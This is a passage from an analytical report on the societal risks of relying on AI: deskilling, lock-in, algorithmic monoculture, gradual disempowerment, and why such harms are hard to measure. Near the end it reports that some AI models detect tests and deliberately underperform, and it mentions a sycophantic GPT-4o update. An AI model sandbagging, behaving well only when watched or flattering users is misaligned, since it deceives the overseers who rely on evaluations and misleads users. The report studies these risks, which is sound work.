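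$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

If AI gives all ten charities the same better idea, with a 30% chance of success, each is better off, but the chance that any of them finds a solution falls to 30%. Experiments so far have measured the similarity of stories, essays and lists of ideas, but not whether whole professions now find fewer solutions.

### A model of joint decline

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, combine the loss of human skill with the effect of AI text on training. Their mathematical model follows three quantities over time: human cognitive ability *H*, the quality of the shared data *Q*, and the capability of AI models *M*. The share of mental work that people hand to AI is *u*, from 0 to 1. With the paper's simplest assumptions filled in, the equations are

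$$\dot H = a(1-u) - buH + r_H$$
$$\dot Q = cH - d\alpha uM + r_Q$$
$$\dot M = eQ - f\beta\alpha uM + r_M$$

The dot means "rate of change". In these equations, people gain ability from work they do themselves and lose it as they offload more. Able people improve the data, and AI-written text makes it worse. The amount of AI-written text increases with both *u* and *M*. Good data improves models, while noise from AI text holds them back. The three *r* terms stand for outside help from education, careful data selection and technical innovation. The other letters are fixed positive numbers that set the strength of each effect.

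Simulations with different settings produced three outcomes:

- **Enhancement:** people offload little, and all three quantities rise together.
- **Fragile equilibrium:** people offload a moderate amount, and outside help keeps the quantities at an acceptable but limited level.
- **Degeneration:** people offload a lot, ability and data quality fall, and models settle at a level with little variety.

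Wu and colleagues describe a threshold in *u* beyond which the system tips from enhancement into degeneration. Their equations don't contain one. For any fixed *u* above zero, the equations have a single stable resting point, and it moves smoothly as *u* changes. If *a* and *b* are both 1 and there is no outside help, for example, human ability settles at

$$H^* = \frac{1-u}{u}$$

which is 4 when people offload 20% of their work, 1 at 50% and 0.25 at 80%. Ability falls steadily with more offloading, but a society that reduced *u* would recover along the same curve. The threshold in the paper's simulation only marks where the slope of the data-quality curve changes most.

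The equations also imply, oddly, that technical innovation, *r*<sub>M</sub>, lowers data quality and has no effect on the level at which model capability settles. This happens because they treat every AI-written page as harmful, however good it is, so a better model does more damage. The evidence on model collapse contradicts this assumption, since filtered and checked AI text can improve training.

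Wu and colleagues present their model as a conceptual framework and did not fit it to data. Nobody has measured how fast ability declines with offloading across a population, or how much that decline lowers the quality of what people publish. The model also gives everyone the same *u* and counts only how much work they hand over, so it would treat a hint and a complete answer as the same. In the school mathematics experiment, complete answers lowered exam scores but hints did not.

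## How dependence becomes hard to reverse

In the model of joint decline, a society that hands less work to AI regains its abilities along the same curve on which it lost them. But a real office that wants to stop using AI may find that the people who could do the work have left, and that it has promised more than it can deliver without the tool. This is an example of *lock-in*, in which a choice becomes difficult to reverse once people have organised around it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that lock-in often results less from technical superiority than from sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate with others. In a standard example, the United States had more than twenty incompatible railway track gauges before its Civil War, and the Union's victory did much to decide which one prevailed. After that, no railway could sensibly change gauge on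 its own, even to a better one.

### An office that can't go back

Suppose a benefits office receives 600 claims a week. A claim takes an hour to decide from the full file, or 15 minutes with an AI summary, and each officer has 30 hours a week for claims. The office starts with 20 officers, who can decide all 600 claims from the full files.

Once the tool arrives, the office stops replacing people who leave. Later the ministry closes a neighbouring office and sends its claims over, which doubles the caseload. Some of the older officers retire, and the new recruits learn the job with summaries. After a few years the office looks like this:

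| | At the start | A few years later |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a week | 600 | 1,200 |
| Officers | 20 | 10 |
| Officers who can decide by hand | 20 | 5 |
| Claims decided in a one-week outage | 600 | 150 |
| Backlog after the outage | 0 | 1,050 |

Ten officers with the tool can decide exactly 1,200 claims a week, so the office has no spare time to clear the backlog. If everyone works three extra hours a week, they can decide 120 more claims each week and clear the backlog in about nine weeks. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the five trained officers are as fast as they used to be.

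The office would need 40 trained officers to give up the tool permanently. If each trained officer can teach two others in six months, the office can go from 5 to 15 and then to 45, so it needs at least a year. With only one trained officer left it would need two years, and with none it would have to find teachers elsewhere. The office could have avoided most of this by keeping a few more people in practice, but none of its decisions was obviously foolish, because each unfilled vacancy saved a salary and claimants got their answers on time.

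*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two pressures that push employers towards dependence on AI. Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose business to rivals that don't. And when firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, they stop investing in the skill, which the paper calls "anticipatory disinvestment". For example, an office might cancel its training course because a better tool is due next year. If the tool turns out to work badly, the office will have no newly trained staff to do the work.

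Most firms are probably not yet in this position, since few report that AI has changed how many people they employ. But a firm could keep all its staff and still let their training lapse, and headcount figures would not show it.

### What happened when the tools stopped

The largest withdrawal of AI models so far began on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company said it could comply only by switching the models off for every customer, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline to comply* (2026) reports that the directive did not specify the national security concerns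 behind it. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) later linked those concerns to cybersecurity. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day.

This was a poor test of dependence. AP notes that Anthropic had released Fable widely only that week and had tightly limited access to Mythos, so hardly anyone could have dismissed staff or rewritten procedures around either model. Because the order covered only these two models, most customers could presumably return to whatever they had used the week before. But the episode does show how quickly customers can lose access to a supplier's models. Neither model had broken down, and thorough testing of Fable would not have prevented an office from losing it.

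After Italy's data protection regulator acted against ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, OpenAI blocked the service there until 28 April. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used records from the code-sharing site GitHub to compare programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. In their first analysis, of more than 8,000 people, Italian output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting around internet blocks also rose in Italy. They found less dramatic effects in a later analysis of more than 36,000 people. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

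ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, so the programmers had not had long to lose their skills. Some also regained access to ChatGPT by getting around the block, which nobody can do when the supplier switches a model off. It is also fairly reassuring that some customer support agents kept part of their improvement during outages. But neither group resembles the office in the example, where half the staff have never done the job without AI.

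### When many institutions use the same model

If every office uses the same supplier, one fault at that supplier can stop them all and leave claimants with no other office to turn to. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled roughly 7,000 flights over five days, while its main rivals recovered sooner from the same fault. The failure did not involve AI, but it shows that the damage from a shared breakdown depends heavily on how well each organisation can recover.

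A shared error in judgment is harder to notice than a crash. Suppose 1,000 creditworthy people each apply to three lenders, and each lender wrongly refuses 10% of them. If the lenders' mistakes are independent, about one person is refused by all three, compared with 100 people if the lenders all use the same model and the same data. Each lender wrongly refuses 100 people in either case, so it would see no difference in its own records.

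*Algorithmic monoculture* is a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that it can lower the average quality of decisions, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same candidates, picking in random order. Each firm uses either its own staff's ranking or an algorithm's ranking, which is the same for both firms.

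An invented example shows how this can go wrong. There are two capable candidates and one poor one. A firm's own staff rank the poor candidate first 20% of the time and second 20% of the time. The algorithm never ranks the poor candidate first, but does so second 48% of the time. Either capable candidate is equally likely to come out ahead of the other. Each firm's chance of hiring the poor candidate is then:

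| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | 22% | 25% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 9.6% | 24% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 24% chance of a poor hire instead of 22%. The loss falls on the firm that picks second, because it has to take the algorithm's second choice instead of getting a fresh opinion from its own staff. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly general conditions, however accurate the staff are, there is an algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them worse off. A good enough algorithm still helps everyone. In the example, both firms would gain if it ranked the poor candidate second less than 44% of the time.

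### Evidence from job applications

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that systems built from shared components would reject the same people more often.

 

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in about 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. One company, pymetrics, screened all of them with software that assessed applicants by how they played online games.

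The software rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If its decisions had been independent at that rate, about 3% of people who applied for four positions would have been rejected for all four. The actual figure was 10%. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected every time. But when the researchers ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, every applicant passed at least 52.

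Shared errors are only one explanation for the repeated rejections. Some people suit these jobs less well than others, so careful employers deciding independently would also tend to reject some of the same applicants. Pymetrics also reused a person's game results for up to 330 days, so one bad session could count against them many times. Bommasani and colleagues compared their data with an experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms, where rejections overlapped about as much as they would if the firms had decided independently. But the experiment's designers had made the applications about equally appealing, so the firms had much less reason to agree.

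These programs were not language models, but LLMs show signs of the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to make the same mistakes, and *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that correlated biases lead to unequal rates of exclusion in hiring. An employer that switches to another company's model may therefore get a less independent opinion than it expects.

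Raghavan has since become more sceptical of the danger. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that a firm with a vacancy will keep going down its list, so the runner-up at one firm can get the job at the next. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A shared algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find, because there is only one ranking to check. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market.

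The argument about vacancies doesn't apply to benefits or loans, because an agency that wrongly refuses an eligible claimant has no vacancy to fill and no reason to look at the claim again. Hedden and Raghavan accept that when every institution applies a fixed threshold, people are more likely to be approved somewhere if the algorithms differ. Monoculture is therefore a stronger concern for the claimant in the earlier examples than for most job applicants.

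### Gradual disempowerment and accumulative risk

Some researchers argue that dependence could eventually cost humanity its influence over its own future. Kulveit and colleagues call this "gradual disempowerment". Their argument doesn't need an AI system that rebels or a sudden jump in ability, and its premises are roughly these:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will.
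2. People influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also because these systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI does that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one can spread. A company that grows rich from AI can lobby for weaker rules on AI.
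6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or change outcomes, and the loss becomes permanent.

The paper compares the result to states funded by oil revenue. Governments that don't need taxes from their citizens have less reason to listen to those citizens. A state funded by AI profits, with AI systems working in its offices and police, would need its citizens even less.

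The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a different route, which she calls accumulative risk. In Jedlička's summary, AI causes many moderate harms, including manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption. These harms reinforce one another and slowly weaken society's ability to recover. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the last step, a critical event that triggers a catastrophe. A healthier society might have survived the event. In Kulveit's account, by contrast, offices and markets can keep running smoothly while people lose control of them.

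The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people who lose their wages could still own shares and land, and that AI could invest for them. It accepts that most people might still end up powerless while a small group of owners and officials controls nearly everything. But it argues that there is no good reason to expect that group to lose control too, unless the AI systems were working against the group's wishes. It also argues that handing decisions to AI could be good if the systems are more competent and really serve people's interests.

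Property protects people less than the objection implies. People who can still work will usually get by if they lose their savings, but people who live entirely on investments depend on a government to enforce their property rights. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that a state that pays everyone an income from AI profits gains economic power over people whose taxes it no longer needs. Neither point explains how the last few powerful people would lose control, so extreme concentration of power seems better supported than everyone losing power.

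The essay also expects people to respond to a gradual problem as it develops, but public institutions have sometimes responded very slowly. The Robodebt scheme continued for years after newspapers had exposed its errors, and the Dutch rule on childcare benefits lasted about ten years. Courts, journalists and politicians did eventually end both. It is unclear whether they could still do so if they relied on the same AI systems as the agencies they were investigating.

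Jedlička objects that both theories include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline. People organise against technology that threatens them, as English textile workers did by breaking machines in 1811–12 and Hollywood writers did by bargaining over AI in 2023. Countries also have different laws and institutions, so a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely. However, Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that AI could help governments predict and suppress protest. Workers whom AI can replace also lose much of their power to strike. Jedlička himself expects that people whose livelihoods depend on AI could form a political bloc to defend it, which would also make dependence harder to reverse.

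Direct evidence for either theory is thin. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and present their experiments as evidence for gradual disempowerment at the level of individuals. But lower scores on three fraction problems after 15 minutes with a chatbot can't show whether governments will stop needing their citizens. The third premise is the most important one to monitor, because most of the later steps fail if AI never replaces human work on the scale the argument requires. So far, AI has not come close to that scale.

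### Whether the harms reinforce one another

Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, make a narrower argument about people's collective ability to form accurate beliefs. They identify three mechanisms: persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading, and feedback loops between people and AI systems. They conclude that the three "likely amplify one another". The word "likely" matters, because the evidence for the separate links varies a great deal:

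| Possible link | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Flattery makes people more willing to use a chatbot again | Randomised experiments found this |
| Making a chatbot more persuasive makes it less accurate | Experiments found this for most methods |
| Relying on a chatbot to judge news weakens people's own judgment | One study of 67 people, who had no comparison group |
| People who have lost practice are easier to persuade | None of the experiments described above tested this |
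| AI suggestions make people's ideas more alike | Several experiments found this, though the result depends on how people get the suggestions |
| Less varied human writing makes later models less varied | Laboratory models lost variety when trained on AI text, but researchers have not shown the full loop in public use |

Even if every link exists, together they may not produce a spiral. Suppose a 10% increase in offloading makes people 10% easier to persuade, which then leads to 5% more offloading. If each round adds half as much as the one before, the total increase levels off at about twice the original. It would grow without limit only if each round added at least as much as the one before. Nobody has measured these rates. Yang and colleagues say AI already causes homogenisation, but they describe society splitting into groups with separate beliefs only as a possibility. They also think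 AI could greatly improve how people form beliefs, though not by default.

### Backups for older technologies

Societies have managed other kinds of dependence by preparing for failure. US hospitals must have emergency generators that start within about ten seconds, and they test them every month. The US aviation regulator keeps a reduced network of ground-based radio beacons so that aircraft can still find an airport if satellite navigation fails. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, about a decade after dropping it.

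People need practice to take over when automation fails. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France aircraft over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots lost control while flying by hand, and all 228 people on board died. In 2013, the US regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Pilots also rehearse emergencies in simulators, where they can make mistakes safely.

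AI is harder to back up than electricity because it does so many different jobs, and because it can keep running while producing wrong results. A generator replaces the missing power exactly, but an officer who takes over from a summary tool has to supply knowledge and judgment. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI weakens the abilities that supervision requires. They recommend that employers rotate staff to protect their attention, train them to recognise fatigue, and set up routines to maintain their professional skills.

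A fallback can work even if it covers only part of what the AI does. If 10% of the office's 1,200 weekly claims come from people with no other income, the five trained officers could decide all 120 of them during an outage and still have 30 hours to spare. The other claims could wait if the agency automatically extended its deadlines. The office would need to identify the urgent claims in advance and keep a list of them where staff could read it without the AI system.

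A contract with a second AI supplier would cover more of the work, and the office could switch within hours if it had already tested the second model on its own files. This protects against an outage or an export ban. It protects less against errors the two models share, because the second may misread the same pay slips. Since January 2025, an EU law has required banks to test their continuity plans and prepare ways to leave important technology suppliers.

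The claims office needs drills to test its plan for working without the AI tool. Switching the tool off for everyone for one six-hour day would leave about 210 claims undecided. If only two trained officers at a time worked without it, the office would fall behind by 36 claims a day. It could compare their speed and accuracy with earlier drills and start training more people if either declined.

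## Why these harms are harder to see than technical failures

A drill without the AI tool can show a claims office how well its staff work unaided, which no test of the tool could reveal. An AI company can study a technical failure internally. Suppose a tester there asks a new model how to treat a child's fever, and it recommends a dangerous dose of a common medicine. The tester can save the question and ask it 1,000 times. If the dangerous answer comes back 30 times, engineers can retrain the model, and the tester can ask again to check whether the change worked.

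Suppose that benefits officers across a country slowly get worse at judging claims. Five years ago their tool was wrong in 10 of every 100 summaries, and they caught 8 of the errors. Today a better tool is wrong in 5, and they catch 3. Two errors per 100 summaries still reach claimants, so the agency's quality figures haven't changed, and every test of the tool shows progress. But if an update pushed the tool's error rate back to 10%, officers who now catch only 60% of errors would let 4 per 100 through, twice as many as five years ago.

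*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that the most serious hidden failures have four features: they look like ordinary work, arise between people and software rather than in one bad answer, build up over time, and weaken the people and procedures that would have caught them. The officers' decline fits all four. But the paper is a perspective piece without new data, so it does not estimate how common such failures are.

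### How a slow harm stays out of sight

Skills fade over years, while developers replace models every few months. A researcher who follows officers for three years will publish results about a tool the officers no longer use, and the supplier can reasonably reply that the new version is different. Experienced officers may also keep standards up until they retire, hiding the loss of skill. Even Robodebt, which used simple arithmetic, ran for more than four years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may choose useless or harmful rules, but those that wait for proof may act too late.

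A harm can also be too small to notice in any one person and still matter across a population. Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot shifted opinion by only 0.034 standard deviations. If judgment fell by that much in a profession of a million people, and the weakest 5% were already unsafe to work alone, the unsafe share would rise to about 5.4%. That would add roughly 3,600 unsafe people, but no manager would notice the change in a colleague. Companies also have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread thinly, arrives late or is hard to trace, according to the International AI Safety Report.

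To measure how AI has affected people, researchers need to compare users with similar people who don't use it. Non-users are getting harder to find, and those who remain probably differ from users in age, occupation or attitude. They also read web pages written with AI and work with colleagues who use it. There may be no unexposed group for studying effects on public knowledge.

AI's effect on people's skills is hard to isolate because other influences change at the same time. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills tested adults in 2022–23, about a decade after its first round, and found that literacy had stagnated or fallen in most participating countries. Chatbots had only just become widely available by then. If scores fall again in the next round, researchers will have to separate the effect of AI from the effects of smartphones, pandemic school closures and whatever caused the earlier decline.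 Better teaching could also offset a real harm from AI and leave average scores unchanged.

The standards for judging work can also shift. A supervisor who used to praise officers for spotting an inconsistent date may start praising them for clearing the queue. If the agency scores officers by how often they agree with the tool, their scores will rise as they stop checking. Some changes in standards are sensible, since few offices now need anyone who can take shorthand. This makes it hard to say which losses count as harm, and researchers have no agreed definition of human autonomy to settle this.

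AI companies know a lot about how people use their products, but outside researchers must mostly rely on what the companies publish. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) notes that there is no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy. Developers of models that people download and run themselves may have no usage records at all. Even complete records would not show what people can still do without AI.

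Finally, the harm may weaken the judgment people need to notice it. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors a month, and officers catch and report 80. If their judgment weakens and they report only 40, a manager reading the log could conclude that the tool is making half as many errors. Some participants in the MIT Media Lab's news experiment also thought they were improving when they were getting worse.

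Kasneci and Kasneci use "calibration debt" to mean a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance the evidence justifies. Satisfactory answers steadily increase reliance, while severe errors may be too rare to correct it. This explanation is plausible and fits the checking rule described earlier, but their graph illustrates the idea rather than plotting measurements.

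### How many people a study needs

Small effects require very large studies. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of announcing an effect when there is none, in either direction. They also want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power. With two equal groups and an effect of *d* standard deviations, the number of people in each group has to be about

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

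The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Here is what the formula gives for three effects from earlier experiments:

| Effect | Size | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 SD | About 120 |
| Fewer fractions solved after using a chatbot | 0.20 SD | About 390 |
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 SD | About 13,600 |

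The covert effect is about 11 times smaller than the overt one, but detecting it takes about 112 times as many people, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. Researchers can reduce the number by testing everyone beforehand and adjusting for their earlier answers. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, the study needs only 1 − 0.8² = 36% as many people, or about 4,900 in each group instead of 13,600.

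A study that is too small can miss a real harm, exaggerate it or get its direction wrong. With 120 people in each group and a true effect of 0.034 SD, the chance of a statistically significant result is about 6%, barely above the 5% expected by chance alone. Any significant result would also exaggerate the effect, because a difference has to reach about 0.25 SD to be significant in a study of that size. Nearly a quarter of the significant results would point in the wrong direction, making a harm look like a benefit.

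These harms are also harder to detect without a group that is unexposed to AI. Suppose using AI lowers a skill by 0.2 standard deviations (SD). In a trial, 90% of the people offered AI use it, but so do 50% of those who agreed not to. The groups then differ in use by only 40 percentage points, and the measured gap shrinks to 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 SD. Detecting that gap takes about 2,450 people per group, instead of the 390 needed if everyone complied.

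Evidence about AI's effects on a whole society will probably remain weaker than evidence about its effects on individuals, because researchers would have to compare countries and can't assign AI to countries at random. Even if they could, there are only about 195 countries, so a study that gave AI to half of them could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

### What incident databases miss

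Reporting systems work well for harm that has a date, a victim and an obvious cause. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain collections of AI incidents, and suppliers of high-risk AI systems in the EU will have to report serious ones. Aviation and other dangerous industries have long used incident reports to find faults.

A harm appears in an incident database only if someone notices it, connects it to AI and reports it. Suppose an AI tool causes 1,000 wrongful refusals. If 10% of the claimants realise that the decision is wrong, 20% of those find out that AI was involved, and 5% of those report it, the database receives one report. Its editors would most likely file it as a faulty summary, and they couldn't tell from it that officers had stopped opening the files.

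Reports are even less useful when a harm makes a common event slightly more common. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a randomised trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Doctors had little reason to suspect the drug when an elderly patient had a heart attack, because many elderly patients have heart attacks anyway. Similarly, officers have always misread files on busy days, and only a count with a comparison group would show that they now do so more often.

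### What tests of the model leave out

Developers can test what a model does before release, but not how a year of use will affect people. Testers also tend to ask single questions or hold short conversations, while the harms described in this report often depend on long ones. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend assessing whole sequences of interaction, including what a system stores in its memory between sessions. Such assessments would detect that a chatbot becomes more flattering by the fifth reply, but not that a user has stopped asking friends for advice.

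A model's test scores can stay the same while its effect on users gets worse. In research by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. According to the International AI Safety Report, these warm models had benchmark scores similar to those of the more reliable models. The report also describes a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in some of which models with strong benchmark results gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

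The UN panel wants evaluators to test the whole deployed system, including the software around the model and the people who use it. For the benefits agency, this would mean giving officers the tool and a set of files, then counting the wrong decisions. Such a test would reveal over-reliance on the first day, but it would have to run for years to reveal deskilling, and suppliers are unlikely to delay a product that long.

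Sudden changes are easier to notice than gradual ones, even when testers miss them. OpenAI, for example, quickly withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model sycophantic. If a profession lost 1% of its skill each year, the decline would be harder to notice because no abrupt change would reveal it.

### How rarely safety researchers study deskilling and addiction

Few AI safety specialists are looking for these harms. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) counted how many papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 dealt with different kinds of risk. They searched for keywords in the titles and abstracts of papers from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

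| Papers in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| All papers at these conferences | About 18,000 |
| AI safety | More than 2,000 |
| Cognitive and mental health | 10 |
| Addiction to AI | 2 |
| Deskilling | 0 |

Only about one paper in 1,800 dealt with cognitive or mental health, while far more covered false information and discrimination. Chalkidis and Søgaard found a similar pattern at a conference on fairness and accountability, which is more open to research on social effects. They also searched companies' published technical documents on seven model families, including GPT, Gemini and Claude. The companies addressed discrimination from the start and gave growing attention to cyberattacks and weapons, but largely neglected deskilling and addiction.

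The count is a good measure of what engineers at these conferences work on, but it understates the amount of research on deskilling. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, such as "skill formation" or "over-reliance". Psychologists, doctors and economists mostly publish elsewhere, as do many researchers who study how people use computers. The Polish colonoscopy study, for example, appeared in a medical journal, so the count would exclude it. The people who build and test models may rarely read this work, which would be more worrying than the undercount.

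Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons for the neglect. Companies concentrate on risks that the law already covers and faults that would put customers off. Violent or sexual content is "tangible", meaning a tester can point to it on a screen, while a loss of skill is hard to identify early. Researchers prefer problems that let them make quick progress and publish. Universities tend to follow the AI industry, which has more money and computing power. Chalkidis and Søgaard say this list rests largely on their own perception. Their evidence doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that many engineers consider the risk small.

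### Regular measurements of models, but not of people

Researchers measure the abilities of AI models almost continuously. The research group Epoch AI combines roughly 40 benchmarks into a single index. In the version of its chart that the UN panel reproduces, the best models gained 15.3 points a year from April 2024, up from 8.1 points a year before that date. The evaluator METR estimates the length of the tasks an AI system can complete by itself, measured by the time a human expert needs. In the same chart, this length doubled every 6.6 months at first and every 4.6 months since October 2024.

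Anyone can look up how much AI models improved last spring, but there is no similar series for what people can do without AI. International surveys test basic skills in schoolchildren and adults, but years pass between rounds, and they don't cover whether a radiologist can read a scan or a benefits officer can read a file. Hospitals and law firms measure the quality of finished work, which increasingly includes the AI's contribution. As a result, nobody can look up whether accountants have become better or worse at working alone.

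Part of the reason is that a computer can run a benchmark overnight, while a test of people requires recruitment, supervision and new questions each time. Money is a weaker excuse for not running such tests. Paying two groups of 13,600 people $20 each would cost $544,000. In early 2026, five large technology companies were making capital investments at a rate of about $650 billion a year, or more than $1 million a minute.

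### What 272 experts said about over-reliance

Where measurements are missing, researchers can ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks for the following five years.

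The experts rated severity on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Separately, each expert picked the three risks that concerned them most. "Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked 8th of 24 among these top concerns but only 20th by severity.

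Saeri and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The experts rated severity only for risks they knew well but chose their top concerns from the whole list, so risks outside their field may have seemed more important because they were prominent. Or the experts may have cared about something that the severity scale didn't fully capture. A gradual loss of skill causes few deaths directly but makes other events, such as a hospital outage, worse, and an expert might have counted the resulting deaths under a different risk.

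The first explanation favours the sceptics, since it implies that the people who know the subject best consider over-reliance less severe than most other risks. But ranks can exaggerate small differences, and the five risks rated most severe were within 0.05 points of one another. One of the harms in this report, false or misleading information, did rank high, coming fifth by severity with an average of 3.44.

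The experts gave all 24 risks, including the one ranked 20th, at least a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. Saeri and colleagues caution that these numbers summarise beliefs and are not tested forecasts. Because the panel gave such high odds to every risk, it may well be too pessimistic in general. The study is therefore better evidence of how experts compare the risks than of how likely any of them is.

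### How two international reports rate the evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers research published before December 2025, is cautious about harm to human autonomy. It describes the findings on critical thinking as early and in need of further study, and those on companion chatbots as mixed. Its evidence on automation bias is firmer. In one randomised experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

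The International AI Safety Report notes that few studies follow people over long periods and that outside researchers have little access to real conversations. Some researchers expect individual losses of autonomy to add up until they weaken institutions, but the report calls such effects "highly speculative" and notes that nobody has a method for detecting them. Without such a method, nobody can show whether the effects are present or absent.

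The UN panel reached a similar judgment in July 2026. It said it could not yet draw confident conclusions about how individual use of AI leads to effects on a whole society, such as weaker civic participation. The panel wrote that existing evidence consists of "snapshots" and does not capture "the cumulative trajectory". Its report is preliminary, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive one in 2027.

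Elsewhere the panel is much less careful, stating that AI-enabled disinformation is undermining a trustworthy information ecosystem and that deepfakes have "heavily influenced" some elections. The Sociable's *AI erodes information integrity, weakens shared reality required for public trust* (2026) points out that the panel's source for the election claim, a Brennan Center for Justice article, says nobody has identified a direct, quantifiable effect on an election's outcome. The Sociable is openly hostile to the UN, but the objection is sound and agrees with the research on deepfakes described earlier. The panel's list of gaps reflects the evidence better than its bolder statements do, and its own case study on elections acknowledges that experts disagree.

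### Why an unseen harm may not exist

If people who worry about hidden harm treat every failure to find it as proof that it is well hidden, no evidence could change their minds. Several fairly large studies have looked for harm and found little. People who used a flattering chatbot for three weeks showed no change in intellectual humility or emotional well-being, and eight weeks of covert argument barely changed people's opinions.

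How much a null result should reassure us depends on the study's power. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that an AI tool lowers officers' skill by 0.2 SD and that it has no effect. A study with 390 officers in each group would miss a real effect 20% of the time and would correctly find nothing 95% of the time if there were no effect. If it finds nothing, the probability of harm falls from 50% to

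$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.20}{0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 17\%$$

A study with 20 officers in each group has only about a 10% chance of detecting the effect. If it finds no effect, the probability that the effect exists falls only from 50% to 49%.

Technical faults can also be hard to see. The UN panel reports that an AI model found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in code that automated tests had run five million times. AI models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and some have deliberately underperformed in experiments. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its faults could be harder to find than a tired benefits officer's mistakes.

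Some social effects are easy to see, however. Anyone can count the questions on Stack Overflow, and the Polish researchers could detect a change because the clinics had records from before the AI arrived. Detecting these effects therefore depends largely on whether somebody was already keeping records. Technical faults are still usually easier to confirm and repair. An engineer can reproduce the OpenBSD flaw by sending two malformed packets and fix it by correcting the software, whereas an agency that discovers a loss of skill has to retrain its staff.

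### How to tell a hidden harm from an absent one

Before it buys a new tool, the benefits agency could plan how to measure the tool's effects. With 40 offices, it could use a *staggered introduction*, bringing the tool to ten more offices every six months in random order. For 18 months it could then compare offices that have the tool with offices that don't. Both groups face the same changes in the law and the same busy seasons, so those can't explain a difference between them. If the tool turns out to be good, some claimants will have waited longer for a better service. The comparison ends when the last ten offices get the tool, so if the agency suspects a harm that takes longer to appear, it needs to keep a few offices waiting longer.

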